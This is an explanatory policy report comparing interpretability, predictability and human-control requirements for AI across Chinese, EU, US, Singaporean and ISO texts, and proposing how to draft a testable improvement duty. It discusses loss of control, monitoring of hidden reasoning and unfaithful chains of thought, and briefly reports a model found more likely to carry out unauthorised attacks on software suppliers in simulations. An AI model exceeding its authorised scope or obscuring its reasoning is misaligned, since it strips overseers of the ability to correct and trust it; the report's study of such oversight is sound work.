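# Interpretability and predictability requirements for AI systems under human control

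## What the requirement says and what its terms mean

Interpretability and predictability requirements call for the makers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make those systems easier to understand and their behaviour easier to forecast. Governments usually pair them with a demand that people stay in control. The two are linked because an operator will struggle to correct or stop a system if she cannot tell what it will do next or why it acted as it did. China's government stated these demands in a single sentence in 2023, and a Chinese standards committee has since developed them into a technical framework. Lawmakers and standards bodies elsewhere ask for similar things in different words.

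### The Chinese texts and their status

Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, according to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report by the state research institute CAICT. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, deals mostly with matters between states, such as sovereignty, open technology and help for developing countries. One sentence concerns developers, stating that "R&D entities should improve the explainability and predictability of AI", raise the quality of their data, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build technology that people can review, monitor and trace.

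The words in that sentence differ in strength. A developer can "improve" by degrees, and a requirement to get better over time, not only to reach a fixed level, is an improvement duty. "Ensure" and "always" leave no room for degrees. Read literally, the sentence requires developers to keep their systems under control now, using an understanding that the government itself says still needs to improve.

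In practice, developers are more likely to meet the wording in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260, the national committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, drew up the framework to implement the Initiative. Under clause 4.1.1(a), explainability and predictability should be "constantly improved" to clearly explain AI systems' internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces and output results.

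These four items differ greatly in how hard they are to supply. Internal structure can mean as little as the type of system and the number of its parts, which the developer knows because it chose them. Technical interfaces are the points where other software connects to the system, and ordinary documentation covers them. An explanation of output results could be anything from a note on what a score means to a full account of one decision. Reasoning logic is the hardest, because nobody can yet write it down in full for a large language model (a system that produces text and, increasingly, acts through software). Supplying only the other three would satisfy most of the clause's wording but do rather little to serve its purpose.

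The clause ends with the condition that the explanation should be "accurately reflecting the process by which AI systems produce outcomes". Researchers call this property faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. A plausible story composed after a decision would fail this condition, even if a user found it helpful.

TC260 names predictability beside explainability but describes only what developers should explain. It doesn't say what they should be able to forecast, how far ahead or how accurately. Readers can infer some of the clause's unstated purpose from the risk that the committee pairs with it. According to TC260, deep learning systems reach their outputs by a "black-box or grey-box" process, meaning that people see little or only part of what happens between input and output. People therefore cannot predict or trace the outputs,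 and when something goes wrong they struggle to correct it quickly or to establish who is accountable. A later clause on research adds the aim of preventing harm from decisions that nobody intended. The committee's table of risks and measures also lists clause 4.1.1(a) as a measure against unreliable output, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. It is less clear how an explanation would correct a false statement, though it might help a reader to notice one.

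It is also unclear who must make the improvements. The Initiative names research and development entities. TC260 presents its technical measures as a shared task for developers, service providers and users, but its ten guidelines for developers mention neither explainability nor human control. The explicit duty to keep AI "subject to human control" falls on users in key sectors, including government departments and operators of critical infrastructure. These users should also be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Under this wording, a power company could be responsible for controlling a system whose workings only the supplier can examine.

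None of this is binding law. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the second version of the framework as guidance, comparable to the voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute. But they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They cite what followed the first version. Four months after its release, TC260 had a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Developers would therefore be unwise to treat clause 4.1.1(a) as only a diplomatic statement.

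Version 2.0, published in September 2025, keeps the requirement. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the same overall structure with more detail in each part. It also says the guidelines are now organized by the stages of a system's life instead of by the parties involved. Version 2.0 has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, and Sheehan and Singer point out that the first principle concerns loss of control and includes a human control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision.

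TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The notice carried by the state news agency, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says the new version continues the same approach and updates the risks and measures. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 notes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and asks whether the pace and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework's status has not changed, and China's foreign ministry spoke of "recommendations" when it presented the new version, as the news agency PTI reported in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). However, according to a Reuters report, The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of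 agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, over many steps, towards a goal.

### Why a neural network is hard to read

The phrase "black box" refers here to neural networks, the kind of program that most current AI systems are. In conventional software, a programmer writes each rule, and if the program refuses a valid password, another programmer can look for the line responsible. Engineers do not write a neural network's rules. They choose a general layout and then train the network, which means letting a procedure adjust the network's numbers until its outputs are good enough.

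A network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as passing it on if it is above zero and passing on zero otherwise. In a language model, the first layer receives text encoded as numbers, and the last gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. The program picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and starts again. A training procedure sets the weights, and no one decides what a given weight is for. The procedure compares the network's prediction with the piece of text that actually came next, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training reward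 answers or actions that the developer prefers.

A trained network contains two sets of numbers that a developer can examine. The weights stay fixed after training, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The internal activity, meaning the numbers that pass between the network's units, differs with every input. A developer can print out all of these numbers exactly, but they have no labels showing what they represent. A network may spread something like "this customer is angry" over thousands of units, and any one of those units may take part in many unrelated patterns.

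TC260 observes that deep networks are normally non-linear as well as large. A single unit can illustrate non-linearity. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. It adds the weighted inputs and the constant, then outputs the sum if it is above zero and outputs zero otherwise. If the first input is 0, the output is zero whatever the second input is. If the first input is 1, changing the second from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to zero. The effect of the second input therefore depends on the first. In a network with billions of weights, the effect of nearly every part depends in this way on the state of many others, so studying the parts one at a time and adding up the findings will not give the behaviour of the whole.

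Chinese developers have increasingly released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, inspect and modify, The Standard reports. This helps outside researchers, who can run experiments on such a model that they could not run on a closed one. But publishing the weights does not explain the model's reasoning logic, because the developer cannot interpret them either.

### Interpretability and predictability

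The official English texts use the term "explainability". Other bodies distinguish it from "interpretability" but disagree on how the two differ. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses explainability for an account of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability for the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. Roughly, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why, in terms that matter to the user. For a refused loan, an explanation in NIST's sense might set out how the model combined income, debts and missed payments into a score. An interpretation would be that the applicant's recent missed payments suggest she would have trouble repaying.

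Many machine-learning researchers distinguish the two terms differently. They call a model "interpretable" if a person can follow it directly, as with a short list of rules, and "explainable" if it needs a second tool to explain it afterwards. Others work on "mechanistic interpretability", which explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it and would count as explainability under NIST's definitions. The Chinese term in the original text, *kejieshixing*, can be translated as either "interpretability" or "explainability", so it does not show which meaning was intended.

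From here on, interpretability means how far a person can correctly find out how and why a system produces its outputs. It covers what the Chinese texts call explainability and both terms in NIST's pair. The definition includes "correctly" because a false explanation adds nothing to interpretability, even if it satisfies the reader. The accuracy condition in clause 4.1.1(a) is there for the same reason. Predictability means how accurately someone can forecast a system's behaviour in a stated range of situations.

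It is tempting to treat these as one property, since knowing how a thing works often helps in forecasting it. They come apart easily:

- **Understood and predictable.** A thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Anyone can read the rule and forecast the result.
- **Understood but unpredictable.** A trading program follows three published rules about when to buy and sell. Every line is clear, yet nobody can forecast its orders for next Tuesday, because they depend on what thousands of other traders do.
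- **Predictable but opaque.** A neural network reads handwritten postcodes and over several years has misread about one in five hundred. The post office can plan around that figure without any idea how the network recognises a seven.
- **Neither.** A company gives a new AI agent access to its email, files and payment system and asks it to cut costs. Its staff cannot read the agent's reasoning from its weights, and they have no record of its behaviour in a job like this one.

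The postcode reader shows why the definition includes "a stated range of situations". Its error rate holds for envelopes like those it has already read. If the post office starts to accept mail from a country where people write the figure 1 differently, the old rate is no longer a reliable forecast. Predictability also depends on the level of detail. It is easy to predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur, but very hard to predict its fifteenth move. A claim that a system "is predictable" cannot be checked unless it specifies the situations and the behaviour.

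### Control and oversight

"Human control" is used even more loosely. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed the management and AI literature and found "control" and "oversight" used interchangeably, including by regulators who require one or both. Manheim and Homewood start from an older definition in the study of company boards, where control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", while oversight means watching what others do.

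They therefore distinguish control from oversight by timing and level. Control takes place before or during operation, as part of running the system, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid them next time. For example, a filter that blocks certain payments is control, while appeals to a human against automated decisions and systems for reporting near misses are oversight.

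Some oversight aims at prevention, such as an alarm that alerts staff to unusual behaviour, or a team that attacks a system before release to find its weaknesses. Manheim and Homewood argue that such measures always depend on control in the end. The alarm prevents nothing unless someone can then intervene. This seems right, and it matters for the Initiative's sentence about developers, which includes both oversight and control. Technology that people can "review, monitor and trace" permits oversight, but a developer could deliver all of that, with excellent logs, and still have no way to stop the system.

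Their scheme counts many measures as control even when no person is involved at the time. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts, for example, because the developer does it beforehand. A narrower definition is more useful for a requirement about *human* control: the ability of identified people to direct, correct, restrict and stop a system in time to make a difference. Training and filters are among the means these people can use. Human oversight is watching and reviewing what a system does, which may or may not include the power to change it.

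The presence of a person proves little in either case. In some systems, an employee's whole job is to approve a decision that the software has in effect already made. Manheim and Homewood call this a veneer of oversight on an automated process, and want anyone who relies on a "human in the loop" to give a substantive argument that the arrangement works. Some processes are too fast for a human to supervise, such as the automatic regulation of fuel injector pumps, so engineers control them with limits defined in advance.

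A newer difficulty is that human operators may struggle to understand and verify oversight done by AI. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies. The companion report on agents lists interruptibility, legibility and human oversight as separate principles, which fits the distinctions drawn here between being able to stop an agent, understand it and supervise it.

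### What a person in control needs

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent run its pumps overnight, with one engineer on duty. She needs the agent to be predictable so that, before her shift, she can forecast how it will behave on a dry night, when a main bursts, or when a sensor fails. She can then decide what limits to set and which alarms to watch.

Suppose an AI agent shuts a valve that it has never shut before, and an engineer needs to know why. The agent may have detected a real leak, in which case she should leave the valve shut. It may be reacting to a faulty sensor, in which case she should reopen the valve and distrust the reading. Or it may have taken an instruction to save energy further than anyone meant, in which case someone has to rewrite the instruction or the agent will do the same thing again. These cases look identical from outside, and interpretability lets her tell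 them apart.

She also needs a means of acting: a manual override, the authority to use it, a way to cut off the agent's access, and a way to run the pumps without the agent. Interpretability and predictability don't provide these. Without an override, she could not control the agent even if she understood it and predicted its behavior perfectly.

She also needs enough time. If a reservoir runs dry in twenty minutes and finding the cause takes thirty, an override that waits for a diagnosis will come too late. Predictability can lengthen the time available by giving an earlier warning. Interpretability can shorten the diagnosis, though an explanation that takes an hour to read will use up time. Any other time she needs has to come from the design of the operation, for instance a rule that the agent must wait ten minutes before any step it cannot reverse.

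An engineer can control a system without knowing the reason for its output if the task is narrow and conditions are stable. People have long controlled things they do not understand by confining them, watching them and being ready to switch them off, and the post office manages its postcode reader this way. This approach becomes less reliable as the task widens. Manheim and Homewood draw on a basic result of control theory, the engineering discipline that studies how to steer machines and processes, which is that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback from it. They hold that if the context changes, or nobody has limited what the system may do, it becomes impossible to design controls that limit its failures.

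Predictions based only on past behaviour are reliable only in situations similar to those already observed. Knowing why a system behaves as it does can extend them to new situations. If the engineer learns that the agent shuts the valve whenever pressure drops, whether or not there is a leak, she can infer that it will also do so when firefighters open the hydrants and lower the pressure, even though nobody has tested it during a fire. Without that knowledge, she would have to either forbid the agent to operate the valve or accept that its behaviour during a fire would first be tested in a real emergency.

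## What laws and official frameworks already ask for

The European Union's AI Act would give the water company's engineer some of what she needs, but not before December 2027. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, such as hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are components of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. If the agent that runs her pumps counts as a safety component of the water supply, its supplier (the "provider") will have to design it so that she can understand and stop it, and the water company (the "deployer") will have duties of its own.

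### High-risk systems in the EU AI Act

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For systems embedded in regulated products, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026) to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts most systems already on the market by the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

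Article 13 covers what a provider must tell a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must state in the instructions for use the accuracy that it tested and that the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might change it. This is quite a well-made predictability requirement because it links the expected accuracy to the conditions in which it holds. For example, a supplier of postcode readers would have to give the error rate and warn that unfamiliar handwriting might affect it.

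The part on explanation is weaker. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. The general duty would still apply, but a deployer can often interpret an output without knowing how the system reached it. For example, a bank may know that a score of 90 means a high chance of default without knowing why a particular applicant received that score.

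Article 14 is headed "Human oversight" but also covers control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to adopt.

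Article 14 comes closer to requiring faithfulness than Article 13 because it says the overseer should interpret the output "correctly". It qualifies this with "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", so the standard is presumably lower when the available tools are poor. Better tools would raise what a deployer could reasonably expect, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to develop them.

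It is also hard to know when an overseer has interpreted something correctly. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2023 study by Han and colleagues, which suggests that asking experienced staff whether explanations make sense to them would be a poor test for a provider to use. In the study, laypeople based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while experts in the subject relied on how well it matched what they already knew. An engineer who expects a leak may accept "leak detected" as the agent's reason, even if the agent was reacting to a broken sensor.

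Article 14 does not specify how much time the overseer must have. The "safe state" may also be hard to define for a system that runs something people depend on. Stopping a water system's pumps, for example, could leave a hospital without water. The article's most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

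The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a duty for systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Consistency helps people forecast a system's overall error rate, but not which cases it will get wrong. The article sets no figures. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and requires providers to declare the relevant accuracy metrics.

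*Article 15*, an unofficial compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, shows what the evidence might look like. It includes yes-or-no checks on whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and limits, and whether it has completed tests under difficult conditions for "safety and predictability". A company could answer yes to both even if its system did badly in the tests. The law is also less settled than such a list suggests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

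Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision based on an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 86*). The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but it need not describe how the model works.

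BEUC, the European consumer organisation, holds in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. This is a fairly practical test of whether an explanation is "meaningful". A loan applicant who is told only that she was refused because of her credit score will understand the reason but can't use it to object. If she is told that the reason was missed payments in March and April, she can produce the receipts. But the deployer can only pass on what it knows, which depends on the provider's instructions under Article 13. Some of the information in those instructions is required only "where applicable".

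The right has a narrow scope. According to Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, it excludes systems used as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a resident could not use it to ask why the pump agent cut off her street. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent right.

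The start date of Article 86 is unclear. The Omnibus postponed only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no "high-risk" system until those rules apply, or that its existing system is exempt under Article 111. Its customer could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a deployer can't safely assume that it has until December 2027 to comply.

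### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models that were already on the market. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article does not mention explanations or human control. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply, covers both.

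The relevant part is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control, which it describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is close to the meaning of human control used in this report, but it omits the condition that people can act in time.

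A signatory has to work out scenarios in which people could lose control, run evaluations, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the results with tiers it defined in advance, mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. The signatory then adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory must reduce the risk before going ahead. The signatory writes its own criteria but must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

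Article 14 requires a means of stopping a high-risk system, whereas signatories to the Code must show that the chance of people losing the ability to stop the model is acceptably small. This is much harder to demonstrate and possibly more useful.

The chapter puts less emphasis on explanation. An appendix lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the sources of systemic risk, so a signatory should consider it when identifying risks. But a signatory could keep the risks acceptable by other means, without making the model any more explainable.

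The Code is more specific about the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before an answer or action. Where this text exists, signatories must give independent evaluators access to it for both the released model and a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Providers often hide this text from the public, and the Code lists monitoring hidden reasoning as an example of what they can do after release. The Code also suggests removing training data that might teach a model to write unfaithful reasoning. The report to the AI Office should include, for example, whether people find a model's reasoning less legible than before. A fall in legibility alone obliges the signatory only to report it.

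Under the chapter, teams that evaluate a model should have adequate access to it, "including, as appropriate," to its activations and gradients. Activations are the internal activity described earlier, and gradients show how the output would respond to small changes in the network's numbers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers work from this data, which few outsiders can get for a closed model. The chapter doesn't require any particular method for studying the data or any particular result, so an evaluation team could have full access and still run only ordinary tests.

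The chapter contains more requirements on predictability, though it mostly doesn't use the word. Evaluations must have "external validity", meaning that their results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. The safety margin must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, based for example on how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A developer whose earlier forecasts were too optimistic should therefore leave a larger margin.

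Adhering to the Code does not settle compliance for good, because the Commission must assess whether codes of practice cover the obligations in Article 55 and publish its view of their adequacy. This requirement appears in the amended Article 56, in the signed text from the Council of the EU (2026).

### Voluntary frameworks and standards

The NIST framework also lists actions for organizations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organization that follows it should explain, validate and document its model and interpret the output in context. It should also show that the system is reliable, record how far its results generalize beyond the conditions in which it was developed, define how people will oversee it, and have a way to disengage or deactivate it if it departs from its intended use. NIST sets no pass mark for any of these, and the organization decides how much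 explanation is enough.

Singapore's AI Verify testing framework covers eleven principles and breaks each into outcomes, steps and evidence. For each step, the company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. Companies can use the framework for their own checks or give the results to an auditor.

Its explainability section has a technical test for "traditional" AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. The company runs a tool that calculates how much each input contributed to the output, and keeps the results. A common method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Suppose a typical applicant scores 70. Heavy debts or missed payments alone would reduce the score to 60, but both together reduce it to 30. If debts are added first, they take off 10 points and missed payments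 then take off 30. In the other order the figures swap, so each factor gets an average of 20.

The arithmetic is correct, but an applicant who read the result could easily expect to gain 20 points by clearing her debts, when she would actually gain 30. A company can therefore complete the test properly and still mislead an applicant about how the model would score her. AI Verify requires the company to keep the values from the tool, but doesn't require it to check whether anyone can make correct predictions from them.

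Under the other explainability check, which also covers generative AI, companies should prefer models that are easier to explain. A company that chooses a less explainable model should document its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs, and apply explanation techniques as part of continuous improvement. One such technique is the counterfactual prompt, where a tester changes one detail of a request and sees whether the answer changes. But the evidence AI Verify lists for this check concerns only the choice of model, so a company could produce all of it without showing what the techniques found. The framework also gives open-weight models as an example of models that can better explain their output, which seems generous because the weights reveal little by themselves.

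AI Verify acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain how a black-box model produced a particular output, and suggests accountability and clear communication in such cases. It describes mechanistic interpretability as "still nascent". For predictability, it includes a repeatability check, in which the company runs the same input several times and sees whether the outputs stay within limits it has set. This tests only a small part of predictability, because a model could answer one question the same way every time and still give a very different answer to the next question.

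The international standards bodies ISO and IEC treat explanation, prediction and control as separate properties. Under their 2022 vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, a system is explainable if the important factors behind a result can be expressed in a way that people can understand. It is predictable if the people concerned can make reliable assumptions about its output, and controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in its functioning. Two technical specifications build on these definitions. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods of explanation for different audiences. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers controllability, including how well an operator can observe a system's state, what it takes to transfer control from the system to a person, and the demands and uncertainties of that transfer. Neither specification is binding unless a law or contract adopts it.

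### Weapons

Military writers have long treated predictability and understanding as conditions of human control, because a commander has to judge an attack's effects on civilians before launching it. She can't do that without knowing what the weapon will do.

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A weapon is technically predictable if it performs as well in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. A drone that searches for tanks may recognise them as reliably in the field as it did in testing, but its operator may still not know which tank it will strike, when it will strike, or who will be nearby, because these things depend on what the drone encounters. Some operational unpredictability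 therefore remains even in a weapon that never malfunctions, and better testing won't remove it.

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or get further input from the operator. Developers must show through realistic testing that a system functions as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most of these requirements concern what the weapon will do and how to stop it. An interface could meet the directive's requirements even if the operator didn't know how the targeting software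 recognises a tank. The directive binds the department and, through it, its contractors. Senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before use.

No international agreement yet sets a comparable rule. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, and a group of government experts has been working on the elements of a possible instrument. Its work will go to a review conference in November 2026. One of the strictest proposals came in 2021 from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under that wording, unpredictability alone would be enough to ban a weapon, which is a stricter standard than any of the civilian texts set.

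### How the demands compare

The table sets these texts side by side.

| Text | What people must be able to explain or predict | For whom | Standard | Evidence | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Meaning of outputs; expected accuracy | Deployer | "Sufficiently transparent" | Instructions for use | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Capacities, limits and outputs | People assigned to oversight | Correct interpretation, with power to override and stop | Oversight measures in the instructions | Yes, same dates |
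| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and robustness | Deployer | "Appropriate" level, consistent over time | Declared accuracy metrics | Yes, same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | One decision and the system's role in it | Person affected | "Clear and meaningful" | None specified | Yes, but start date unclear |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Systemic risks, including loss of control | AI Office and evaluators | State-of-the-art methods; acceptable risk | Model report, evaluation results, sample outputs | Article 55 yes; Code no |
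| NIST framework | Model, and output in context | The organization and those it serves | Set by the organization | Its own documentation | No |
| AI Verify | Factors behind outputs; choice of model | Company, auditors and users | Mostly set by the company | Tool results and written reasons | No |
| ISO/IEC specifications | Factors behind results; system state during handover | Varies | No fixed threshold | Varies with method | Only if a law or contract adopts them |
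| US Directive 3000.09 | Behaviour in realistic conditions | Commanders and operators | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Realistic tests and senior review | Within the department |

Article 86 is the only binding text here devoted to explaining individual decisions. AI Verify, which is voluntary, asks companies to tell people which factors led to a decision that affects them, for example that a shopper was shown a product because she bought a similar one. Articles 13 and 14 concern how well deployers understand a system's outputs in daily use. NIST comes closer to asking for an understanding of the model itself. The Chinese framework's phrase "reasoning logic" seems to call for knowing how a model reasons, but none of the binding texts requires this. The requirements are weakest for the most capable models. Evaluators may get access to the internals of these models, but no one has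 to explain them.

Most of the civilian texts are also written for systems that produce an output for a person to consider. An AI agent may take forty actions before anyone looks. Article 14's stop procedure would still help, but "interpreting the output" poorly describes working out why an agent closed one valve, then opened another and deleted an alarm. Bengio and colleagues observe that governance mechanisms for agents are only beginning to emerge.

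The standards are vague throughout. Ramachandram and colleagues note that few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation, and that most do not specify how to evaluate explainability, which metrics to use or how to report the results. They suggest that this may be because AI has so many uses. That is a fair reason for a general law to be vague, but the vagueness leaves whoever writes the guidance, or the company itself, to set the actual standard.

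Other frameworks besides China's also call for improvement over time. AI Verify tells users to refine their methods and thresholds as better approaches to explainability appear. NIST's advice on system updates includes measurable activities for continual improvement, though these concern the system in general. The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep their risk management at least at the state of the art and to reassess it at least every twelve months. Articles 13 to 15 do not call for improvement, and a system that never got better would satisfy Article 15's requirement for consistent performance.

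A company can also keep up with the state of the art without improving its understanding of its models. Every leading developer might adopt a training method that makes models more capable and their written reasoning harder to follow. A company could then understand each new model less well than the last and still comply with the Code, as long as it used the best available methods to study its models, reported the change to the AI Office and kept its overall risks acceptable. The Chinese clause would forbid this if it were binding and anyone could measure compliance with it.

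## Writing a duty of constant improvement that can be tested

China's TC260 calls for explainability and predictability to be "constantly improved", but clause 4.1.1(a) is unenforceable as it stands because it sets no baseline, measure or rate of improvement, and no consequence for failing to improve. A developer could claim to comply by adding one diagram to its documentation each year. To make such a duty testable, a drafter has to specify what must improve, the baseline, the measure, the amount of improvement required, and the consequence of falling short.

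### Five choices for the drafter

The duty could apply to one model, to each of its successors, or to everything a developer offers. A duty on one model has limited reach, because a trained model can't itself become clearer. The tools and records that people use to study it can still improve, which matters for a pump agent that may run for ten years. A duty on successors covers changes in the models themselves, but the drafter has to define a successor. Otherwise a developer could give a less understandable model a new name and claim it has no predecessor. If the duty covers everything a developer offers, the developer could raise its average understandability by improving a small translation model that causes little concern.

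Some duties apply to the organization instead. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, requires an organization to continually improve its "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which it handles AI. Auditors can check and certify this. But a company could improve its procedures every year while its models became harder to understand. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar check in its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. The review does not cover substantive outcomes.

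Comparing each new model with the developer's best earlier model prevents small losses from adding up. They can add up if the baseline is the last released model, which is the obvious choice, and the duty lets each successor be slightly worse to allow for chance. Five successors that each lose one point would then leave the developer five points below where it started. The best score on record is probably partly due to luck, though, so later models face a slightly unfair target. The baseline should not be a model that the developer trained but never released, because the developer could then train a poor one on purpose and beat it.

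Choosing how to measure improvement is the hardest part of drafting the duty. For predictability, assessors could study a model, predict in writing what it will do in situations they have not seen, and then run it to check. For interpretability, the drafter could require a test of whether people given an explanation find a planted fault more often than people without one. Developers should not see the test cases in advance or train on the measure. A model trained to write tidy reasoning, for instance, may also learn to leave out what a reader most needs to know.

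Two sensible measures of the same property can also disagree. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both findings can be true because the tests covered different situations. If a duty only requires models to get better at staying within scope, the developer can choose whichever test favours its model.

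The drafter also has to set a rate of improvement and an interval, such as each release or each year, because "constantly" can hardly mean every day. A fixed yearly gain in percentage points becomes impossible near the top of the scale, because a model that people forecast correctly 98% of the time can't gain another five points. Requiring a percentage cut in the remaining errors avoids this. If assessors now get 18 cases in 100 wrong, a cut of one-tenth would bring that down to about 16. But any rate set years ahead is a guess about future research, so it is easier to defend a rule that predictability must not fall than a required rate of improvement.

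### Four forms of the duty

A fixed threshold is the easiest form of the duty to understand. For example, assessors might have to forecast a model's behaviour correctly in at least 80% of cases. The figure can reflect what the user needs, since a water company can work out how many surprises a night its engineer could handle. But the threshold only requires improvement if it rises over time, and a developer has no reason to exceed the current one. The developer could also reach it by choosing easy cases.

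Thresholds can become harder to judge as models approach them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. That threshold concerned what the model could do, which developers have more practice measuring than how well people understand it.

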